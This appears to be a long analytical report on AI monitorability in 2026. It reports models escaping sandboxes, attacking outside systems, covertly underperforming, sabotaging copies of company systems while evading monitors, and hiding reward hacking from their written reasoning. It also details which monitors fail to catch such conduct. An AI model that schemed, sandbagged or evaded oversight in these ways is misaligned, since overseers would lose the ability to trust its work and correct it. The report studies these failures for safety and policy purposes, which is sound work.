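| Trying different prompts | Unreliable, because honest models' scores rose too |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation | No use |
| Probes for deception | Correct on one underperforming model, but with false alarms on others |
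| Probes for sandbagging (after the contest) | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Adding random noise to the model's internal settings (after the contest) | Sometimes raised scores, whether or not the model was underperforming |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret (after the contest) | Found some suspicious features, but might not have changed the outcome |
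| Training on a correct example from the same test | Restored full performance in both underperforming models, but improved some honest ones too |
| Training on an example from a different test | Worked on one underperforming model but not the other |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement |

The probes had pointed to Cedar in many of the first-phase tests, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act because it had no good way to tell a correct alarm from a false one. A company that adopts probes will face the same problem when it needs them most, which is when a probe raises an alarm about a model whose transcripts look innocent.

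Training on a correct example was the most successful method. The blue team repeatedly trained the model on one worked solution to a task from the test and measured how much its score rose. Cedar improved sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict to say that Cedar was holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on the test where another model, Oak, was also holding back. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. But an honest model also gained 10 points on a difficult science test after this training, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

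For a safety test, it may be enough to remove a model's underperformance without proving that it was deliberate. Taylor, Black and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from a test before relying on its results, because a model that recognises the test might hide an ability. But this requires correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. The tester also needs permission to train the model, and AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers don't always have it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

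Including a trial round, the study covered only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate detection rates. Both underperforming models in the main contest came from the same base model, Llama 3.3. Real sandbagging might also be harder to remove than the kind the red team trained into its models.

Sandbagging by a real model might also be easier to detect, since the model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and a monitor could read that reasoning. The red team's models didn't need to do this. In 2025 the researchers thought this probably made the contest harder than auditing the models that existed then. That is less certain now that GPT-6 Astra can do much more reasoning without writing it down. According to *White Box Control at UK AISI*, AISI found no sign of sandbagging when it checked data from its past tests, though it did find some evaluation awareness.

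### Limits on what an agent can reach

Access limits don't depend on evidence about an agent's intentions, because the same rules apply to every request. In the billing example, the company would first list what the job requires: the program's source code, a copy of the test data and permission to run tests. It would then give the agent an account that can reach only those things, block all other connections, and require an engineer's approval for anything irreversible. If the agent found an administrator's password, it couldn't use it to log in to the payments database, because that connection would be blocked.

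Limits of this kind might have prevented AISI's July incident. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that no model had escaped from its sandbox, because AISI had intentionally permitted internet access. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) argues that the agents' access was broader than their intended authority. Allowing connections only to a short list of approved sites would have blocked most attacks on outsiders, whatever the agents were thinking. But it would also have made the test less realistic, because a real attacker would have the open internet. Companies face a similar trade-off, since an agent with less access can do less useful work.

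The day after AISI's December report, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published an argument against relying too heavily on containment. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) writes that AI companies were quick to tighten containment after agents broke out of tests during the summer. Verma argues that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities.

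A company can prevent some harms by withholding something the agent would need to cause them. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack a stranger's server, one without payment credentials can't transfer money, and one that can't read the files containing a model can't steal the model. As long as these limits hold, they prevent the harm even if nobody learns that the agent tried. Limiting the quantity of something an agent can use also reduces harm without detection, but doesn't rule it out. An agent that can spend £100 a day could still waste £3,000 in a month before anyone noticed.

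Verma's argument is much stronger for harm that an agent can do with the access its job requires. The billing agent has to be able to edit tests, so access limits can't stop it from weakening one. Nor can they stop an agent from writing subtly faulty code or slanting the results of a safety experiment. Someone has to detect the fault, either in the agent's behaviour or in the finished work. These cases matter most inside AI companies, where agents need broad access to work on the next generation of models.

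Limits can also fail. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* describes how, in July, OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet from an isolated test environment. Without detection, an agent can keep trying until a limit fails, and the company may not know that it has failed.

Even a mediocre monitor makes a good limit far more effective. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a limit each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. If nobody notices the failures, it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each failure, and shuts the agent down when it notices one, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

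Limits may help monitors in return. If a company closes off the simple routes, an agent has only the most complicated ones left, and the monitor in AISI's December sandbox test nearly always detected those. The company can also treat a blocked request as a warning. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes a classifier that checks for signs that a model is trying to escape from a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier can block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

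### Investigating incidents from records

If prevention fails, a company needs to find out what happened. Investigators can use the agent's transcript and records that other systems keep independently, such as network traffic, logins and changes to files. They usually begin with an alert or a complaint, stop the affected agents and put the records in chronological order. They then search other runs for similar behaviour, because the first case may not be the only one.

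Two incidents in AISI's cyber tests set off security alerts that did not depend on reading the agent's reasoning. The July incident came to light through independent records. According to Paubox, the data that triggered the alert was leaving through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. In the other test, a faulty set-up made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI reported that this triggered an ordinary security alert and did no damage.

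Searching past transcripts has many of the same weaknesses as live monitoring. AISI used an AI monitor to count how often models had cheated in its tests, and checked the monitor against cases that people had found by hand. AISI still described its totals as lower bounds, because the monitor could have missed some cases. If a monitor finds 40 cases and catches 80 per cent of the known examples, the true number is probably about 50, but it could be much higher if the known examples were easier to catch than the rest.

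People can also read a random sample of transcripts, which doesn't rely on a monitor to choose the right ones. If AISI's staff had read 12 of the 122 July runs at random, they would have had about a 66 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten affected runs. This is much less practical when misbehaviour is rare. With ten bad runs in 100,000, a company would have to read about 10,000 transcripts for a similar chance, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. AISI has released a tool called Transect that can reduce the reading time by helping people follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

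Records are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. AISI needed Mythos 5's written reasoning to discover that the model had been treating real people as part of the test. If reasoning becomes less informative, investigators will still be able to show that an agent edited a test or contacted a server, but they will find it harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate act and may fix the wrong problem. Records can't undo harm, and they are useful only if the company keeps them long enough and stores them where the agent can't change them.

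### Which fallbacks are ready

Companies can use access limits and independent records now, even if they only rent a model over the internet. Developers and others who can train the model can also train it on correct examples before a safety test, if the test has answers they can check. Probes are ready to use as a first filter for harmful requests that takes little compute, as Google's use of them shows.

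It is less clear whether developers should rely on probes to catch agents that misbehave. Hollinsworth and colleagues strongly recommend them for any potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking skills. Probes cost little to run, so a developer has good reason to add them to its existing monitors. But the evidence comes from staged tasks and doesn't yet justify replacing those monitors with probes. Sparse autoencoders and the noise method are further from practical use, and no method in AISI's contest could reliably identify which models were holding back.

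The fallbacks that are ready can therefore block particular actions, restore hidden performance or establish what an agent did, but none can yet replace readable reasoning as evidence of what an agent is trying to do.

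## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said and done

None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly to AISI's December report in the first days after its release. Their positions come from earlier publications, mostly from September to November 2026. OpenAI has published the most about monitorability, and its assessment became much more pessimistic within a year.

### OpenAI's 2025 evaluations

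For *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI assembled 13 evaluations covering 24 simulated environments. In each, an agent does a task, and a monitor that is given some or all of the record answers a question about what the agent did. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the agent's answer. In a process evaluation, they give the agent a problem with only a few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the agent took. In an outcome evaluation, they ask the monitor about something they can check in the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

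OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (TPR) by its true negative rate (TNR):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The TPR is the share of cheating that the monitor catches, and the TNR is the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating and clears 95 per cent of honest work scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by tossing a coin scores 0.25. The score is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how much work false alarms would create.

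OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper, describes most leading reasoning models as fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. A clear exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where the models' reasoning revealed very little.

The researchers had several reasons to suspect that reinforcement learning would make models harder to monitor. Limits on reasoning length encourage a model to write less. A model might also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a poor reward, or its writing style might drift. The researchers therefore tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. They concluded that training at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but stressed that they had studied only two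 runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

Their experiment on pretraining was less reassuring. They trained a family of models in which the largest used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A company could therefore improve monitoring by choosing the smaller model, but it would need more computing power and lose a little ability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, and one mid-sized model did not fit the trend.

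They also found that a monitor could learn more by questioning the agent afterwards, for example by asking whether it had done anything "sketchy". This helped most when the agent had written little reasoning the first time. The reasoning behind the agent's reply revealed more than the reply, so the technique also depends on readable reasoning.

### Criticism of the evaluations

OpenAI released most of the datasets in April 2026, and outside researchers who used them have criticised several parts of the design. The intervention evaluations keep only the questions on which the hint has a clear effect for a given model, so two models' scores can come from different sets of questions, sometimes quite small ones.

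The outcome evaluations come closest to measuring what an overseer wants to know, but it can be hard to establish what the agent did. One set of coding tasks is supposed to be impossible without cheating, because the program has to be much shorter than a reference solution. Some of the limits can be met, however. In one task with a limit of 96 characters, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program of 93. In other tasks the limit was so implausible that the model treated it as a typing error and changed it, which may or may not count as cheating. A monitor that does not flag either case as cheating is marked down, even though its judgement might be sound.

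OpenAI has partly addressed this with a new filter for the intervention evaluations, introduced in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The filter uses some of a model's runs to select questions and others to calculate the score, so the same lucky runs can't both qualify a question and raise its score. This makes each score less sensitive to chance, but two models can still face different questions. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that its evaluations might lack realism and that models might recognise them.

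The suite is still of some use, but these weaknesses are a reason to give more weight to large differences across many environments than to a small change in the average.

### Why OpenAI changed its forecast

As late as March 2026, OpenAI was reporting the good news that its models had little control over their chain-of-thought reasoning and that post-training reduced that control further. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* noted that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first OpenAI model whose system card included a controllability score.

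GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes an explanation by Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 warning, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Korbak's team had found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations of models, this control also correlated strongly with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

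The study OpenAI published on 10 November links unwritten reasoning to pretraining and architecture, and links control over the reasoning text to reinforcement learning and model-generated data.

The link with pretraining makes sense, because a model that predicts text better presumably has to work out more before it writes anything. It also fits the 2025 experiment, in which larger models needed less written reasoning to reach the same level.

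A model's architecture determines how much computation it can do between one token and the next. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that passes the same text through some of the model's layers more than once. Each extra pass lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down. The report caused alarm because a developer could keep adding passes until the model had little need for written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. OpenAI says the technique contributed little to Astra's decline.

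*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI believes this but doubts that greater general ability explains the rest, because the decline was much steeper than anyone would have expected from earlier models. It also argues that people should hope OpenAI is wrong, because OpenAI could reverse a decline caused by a particular design choice, whereas one caused by ability itself will appear in every company's models.

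*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the study's finding about reinforcement learning. Developers had tried to supervise only what a model said to others and leave its reasoning alone. But modern agents mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so the boundary between reasoning and messages has blurred. A model that learns to adjust its messages may learn to adjust its reasoning as well. Training on text written by other models could have a similar effect if that text includes reasoning written on request, though this is only one possibility.

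The 2025 and 2026 results don't directly contradict each other. In 2025 the researchers counted how often a monitor gave the right answer about a model. In November 2026 they studied newer models and measured two abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. However, reinforcement learning's effect on controllability changed direction within about six months, so the 2025 result is no longer good evidence that this kind of training is harmless.

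OpenAI states in the November study that monitorability is a "core pillar" of its safety cases. It says monitors can also use actions or internal activations, but that it has so far relied on the chain of thought (CoT) as well. The company therefore expects one of the main supports of its safety argument to weaken as its models improve. Pachocki writes in the essay that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

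### GPT-6 Astra in ordinary tests

OpenAI published Astra's results alongside the model on 3 September. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which researchers asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI did report them in considerable detail.

It ran the evaluation suite without asking Astra to hide anything, and used the older GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it could see everything.

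Most of the decline occurs because Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments. This suggests that a company could partly remedy the decline by running Astra at a higher reasoning effort and paying for the extra computation, which is another form of the monitorability tax.

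The gap remained in two environments, one testing for destructive actions and the other for whether a patient's stated opinion influences an answer about health. In both, something in the prompt had changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of it, and longer reasoning doesn't help a monitor much if it leaves out the real cause.

Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, but only part of the difference was a real improvement. In two environments, Astra disclosed more in its final answers about what had influenced them. OpenAI traced other gains to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In one environment, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully, an advantage that a later model could easily lose.

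### Astra under instructions to hide

OpenAI then tested what Astra could do if it tried to evade monitoring. On the controllability test, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of responses with between 750 and 1,250 tokens of reasoning, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In AISI's own test, the figures were 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol.

In the most realistic evaluation, OpenAI recreated parts of its own computer systems and restored coding work that its employees had given to agents. It told the model to finish the work and to evade a monitor while committing sabotage, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model files. Other evaluations covered escaping from a sandbox, attacking a decoy server and deliberately underperforming on a test.

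| What Astra did | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that read reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged a copy of OpenAI's systems | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Caught nearly all cases |
| Escaped from a sandbox | Missed some cases, mainly at low reasoning effort | Caught every case |
| Attacked a decoy server, knowing that a monitor was reading its reasoning | Caught far fewer than the 100% it caught when Astra had not been told | Caught every case |
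| Underperformed on questions about dangerous knowledge, with instructions to hide it | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
| Underperformed on coding tasks, with instructions to hide it | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

In the last column, the rows for the two underperformance tests use the first layer of OpenAI's actual monitoring system. The other rows use monitors that OpenAI set up to look for the behaviour being tested, which makes their task easier.

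The table shows that a monitor with access to Astra's actions can make up for uninformative reasoning when the harm requires conspicuous actions, but not when the harm looks like an ordinary failure. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer leaves the same record as one that doesn't know the right answer, unless its reasoning reveals the difference. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

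OpenAI's real system also did worse than the specialised monitors in the sabotage evaluation. It gives each problem a priority and alerts the security team immediately only for the highest. Astra sometimes avoided that rating. A lower rating still creates a record, but somebody may read it too late to prevent the harm.

OpenAI also asked Astra to be either more or less monitorable while it attempted the impossible coding tasks. Astra could make itself less monitorable but not more. It therefore seems unable to mislead testers by looking unusually open during a test, but it could still mislead them by behaving normally in the test and revealing less afterwards.

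In a test by OpenAI, Astra could not hide long reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI told it to secretly solve mathematics problems that required between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it did software work. Astra solved them, but the monitor, which saw its reasoning and actions, detected the extra work every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning.

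*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this limit is too generous. Even if a monitor reads its written reasoning, a model could use that reasoning for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan and leave out only the plan's purpose. The mathematics test could not show this, because its monitor was looking for any irrelevant mathematics, which made the whole side task suspicious.

### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

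OpenAI says the main protection against misaligned behaviour is the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend, and that monitoring is an additional layer. It says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade, though in the decoy-server test Astra became harder to catch after researchers told it about the monitor without asking it to evade. OpenAI also says that Astra respects security and safety limits more reliably than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

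That last figure depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor detects. If a monitor detected 90 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45 per cent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often. Such a large fall in detection is unlikely for obvious misbehaviour, since monitors that could see Astra's actions caught nearly all of it in the sabotage tests, but it is more plausible for subtle misbehaviour. OpenAI updated the system card six days after release to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

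OpenAI also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour in training carries over to other situations. The card gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it. A commitment to a minimum score on a fixed set of tests, at a stated reasoning effort, would be much easier to check.

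Some OpenAI staff want the whole industry to adopt limits. Micah Carroll, a researcher there, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible development quite soon and has called for companies to agree on shared bounds. Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

### How OpenAI has changed its monitoring

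Much of OpenAI's recent work on monitoring followed an incident earlier in 2026, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing, then tightened them again when it realised how good Astra might be at hacking. It encrypted copies of the model and began monitoring all internal use in which Astra models can call tools. The monitoring system can alert people, who can stop the work. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before they became widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

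METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) then reported in October gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This extends coverage significantly, because a model in training may already be highly capable but has not yet been through pre-release checks.

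In OpenAI's internal system, probes read the model's activations, a model reviews the agent's work, and an AI agent investigates suspicious cases. Another automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current traffic.

In September, OpenAI was still investigating activation monitoring as one of several alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring. By 29 October, probes were the first layer of the system.

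Outside organisations will be able to examine some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to work inside the company assessing the alignment of its models, and its safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover secure on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The publication terms will largely determine how much the public learns. An assessor that finds a serious gap has good reason to give OpenAI time to fix it before publishing, but a long delay would leave outsiders relying on an old description of the system.

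Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described monitoring as one of several protections. OpenAI confines models to sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them. A sandbox does not stop a model from deliberately underperforming, because the model can do that without leaving the sandbox.

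### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have defended the value of written reasoning. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list norms around chain of thought among their team's highlights. They believe the team's work helped move the field away from the view that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

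The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon contains evidence of how a developer can damage that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's account of a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

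The model also appeared to cheat more. Features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking rose by 26 per cent. But terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, so a developer that watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, a model that began with 100 hacks would have gone from about 11 hacks that its reasoning didn't mention to about 46.

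Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, and it supports one of the main warnings in the 2025 paper. But the small run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't measure how monitorable Argon is. AISI's finding that Argon wrote about an evaluator reading its reasoning doesn't measure that either, though it shows that Argon can take a reader into account.

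Cheng also compared several companies' models on the controllability test in October. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its reasoning than any newer model in the comparison. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test did not yet exist. Gemini models, including some of the weaker ones, generally had more control than OpenAI's. General ability therefore can't be the only cause of controllability, and differences in training probably matter too.

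### Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The figure was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, which accounted for most of the misconduct in AISI's July incident.

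This is a large improvement, and it is compatible with AISI's finding that 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts went unnoticed, because a model can be less likely to try to leave a sandbox even if it is better at leaving unnoticed. Anthropic's figure appears to show how often the model oversteps unprompted, while AISI asked it to escape and measured how well it could.

Anthropic cautioned that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In an extreme case, if the model suspected a test in 90 per cent of the scenarios and never overstepped in those, its rate of overstepping in the rest would be 31 per cent, not far below Mythos 5's rate. If it suspected a test in half of the scenarios and likewise never overstepped in those, the rate in the other half would be only 6.2 per cent. The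 low overall rate is therefore much more convincing if suspicion has little effect on the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also disclosed in a risk report that it had accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. The commentary suggests this could be why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models, a difference that Astra has now eliminated. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Google's experiment shows that such pressure can make a model mention its misconduct less, but that is different from being able to follow instructions about its reasoning.

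### How the three companies compare

The companies have published different kinds of evidence, so their figures don't support a ranking of whose models are easiest to monitor.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on monitorability | Scores on its evaluation suite, controllability, and success against its own monitors | Silent reward hacking in a small training run | Controllability, covert sabotage tests and suspicion of being tested |
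| Training pressure on the reasoning text | Says direct pressure did not cause Astra's decline | Found that it made cheating less visible | Disclosed that it applied some by accident |
| Outside scrutiny | AISI's tests, METR's test of its monitoring, and embedded assessors | AISI's tests | AISI's tests and METR's reviews of its risk report |

Of the three companies, OpenAI has published the most information that outsiders can use. It has released much of its evaluation suite, so another company could run the same tests, and it has published results that reflect badly on its own model and monitors. Its documents may make Astra look worse than competing models partly because OpenAI searched harder for problems.

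Anthropic's public goals are less specific than the safety argument in its risk report. Cheng observed in the autumn that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of its highest priorities, contained no goal for alignment. The company may well be pursuing alignment goals privately, but outsiders can't hold it to them.

Measuring how a pretrained model's perplexity relates to its unwritten reasoning is simple and would make the companies' evidence more comparable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks every leading developer to publish this relationship. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores for their pretrained models, but credits only OpenAI with publishing how these relate to unwritten reasoning. If the relationship is similar at all three companies, better pretraining will probably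 make everyone's models harder to monitor. If one company's models do less unwritten reasoning than the others' at the same perplexity, the other companies could try to find out what it is doing differently.

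## How outside researchers and lawyers have responded

No outside researcher appears to have published a direct reply in the first three days after AISI published its December report. Verma's essay on containment appeared the day after the report, but it concerns the summer's incidents. The main outside proposals were written before the report, mostly from September to November 2026, so they do not take its figures into account. Several were responses to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

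The argument about Astra began just before its release on 3 September. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". In *Red Alert*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line, because such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raised the possibility that models are getting safer even as they get harder to monitor.

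### Designs that let a model reason without text

Recurrent depth, the technique The Information attributed to Astra, raises the limit on unwritten reasoning but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has 100 layers and sends each token through the middle 50 three times instead of once. It then does 200 layers' worth of work per token, but still has to write out any reasoning that needs more steps than that.

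A more radical design, which researchers call latent reasoning, would have no such limit. The model would feed the list of numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, without first turning it into a word. After 1,000 rounds, the same 100-layer model could do 100,000 layers of work in a row, and a monitor would have nothing to read.

Developers have a reason to want models to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because the lists can carry more information from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, while a list of 10,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits. A model could use only a fraction of that capacity, but it would lose less of its work between steps.

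Agents could also send each other such lists instead of written messages. If one agent diagnosed the fault in the billing program and another edited the test, a monitor would see the edit but not what the first agent had told the second. They might also share memories in this form, or pass on part of the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results a model keeps as it reads.

### What Redwood Research wants companies to disclose

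Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, responded a week after Astra's release. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to reveal enough about these designs for outside scientists to judge the effects, but does not ask companies to abandon them.

Companies would regularly report how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or communication. Redwood suggests measuring this with Google DeepMind's "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of computation a system can do without passing through something people can read. In the examples above, this depth would be 100 layers for the ordinary model, 200 with recurrent depth and 100,000 after 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning.

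The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood would include prototypes because public understanding has to keep up with research on new architectures, and because it costs a company less to drop an unsuitable design early.

Redwood also wants companies to publish what they know about the monitorability of these models and let outside experts check it, perhaps every six months. The experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Finally, each company would explain in a published policy which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would convince it that one is acceptable, and how it trades performance against monitorability. It would also indicate how much of its research effort goes into such designs.

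The obvious objection is commercial secrecy. Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but tries to keep the amount small. A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth, which would reveal little to competitors about how it achieved that depth. Outside assessors would not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them in confidence.

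Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which shows that a company can disclose this kind of information without publishing a design. Redwood's version would add a published method, coverage of internal prototypes and an outside check. The check is the least certain part, because interviews can establish only what employees know and are willing to say. If only a handful of people know a prototype's design, the company could easily guess which of them had spoken to the assessor.

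### Whether the measures would detect the problem

A more serious weakness of depth as a warning sign is that a company can report a modest depth and still have a model that is much harder to monitor, since OpenAI found that better pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning.

Redwood proposes another measure that doesn't depend on depth. A company would test how well a model performs without written reasoning, express the result on the same scale as its overall ability, and check whether a new method raises performance without written reasoning unusually fast. Redwood suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one. Suppose earlier models gained 10 points without written reasoning for every 10 points they gained overall. A method that added 5 points overall and 15 without written reasoning would stand out. But a new generation of models that gained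 20 points on both would fit the trend, even though it could do far more that a monitor couldn't see. The comparison can therefore show that a particular method made models harder to monitor, but it would not detect a decline in monitorability that comes with general progress.

Stress tests with hidden side tasks, like those AISI ran in June, come closer to what an overseer needs to know. Redwood proposes that testers increase their effort in stages, starting with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then searching for better instructions, and then training the model to hide the side task. Redwood thinks some training is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

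It also proposes experiments on misbehaviour that happened in real use. Researchers would check whether the model's reasoning states its decision to misbehave, look for the largest steps missing from the text, and see whether a weak monitor would have noticed. They could then train the model to hide its intentions in some of these cases and test whether it also gets better at hiding them in others. Such experiments would avoid one weakness of AISI's tests, which is that researchers devised the misbehaviour.

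| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | A design that permits much longer unwritten reasoning | Better unwritten reasoning at the same depth, and agents that share parts of their cache |
| Ability without written reasoning, relative to overall ability | A method that improves unwritten reasoning unusually fast | A decline that keeps pace with general progress |
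| Stress tests | A model that can evade a monitor when told or trained to | How often a model would do so on its own initiative |

A company might also learn to do well on these measures without becoming safer, for instance by finding a way of calculating depth that makes its own figure look small. Redwood says companies should publish their method and apply it to open models too, so that a trick that halved a company's own figure would also halve the figure for open models. Stress tests are harder to protect, because a company that knows the tasks can train on them. Cotra already sees this problem in alignment benchmarks, where it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to game the test. Redwood would have outside experts run their own experiments, which helps as long as the company doesn't know the experiments in advance.

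### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argues that outsiders who see only a finished model will miss much of the danger, however good their tests are. It draws on the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before there was a finished model to test.

Apollo describes three limitations of such tests. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, when the model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself or try to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors, rules and habits, which a tester can't find by questioning the model. And a model may recognise a test. An evaluator inside the company can also examine training records and ordinary work, where the model has fewer clues that anyone is evaluating it.

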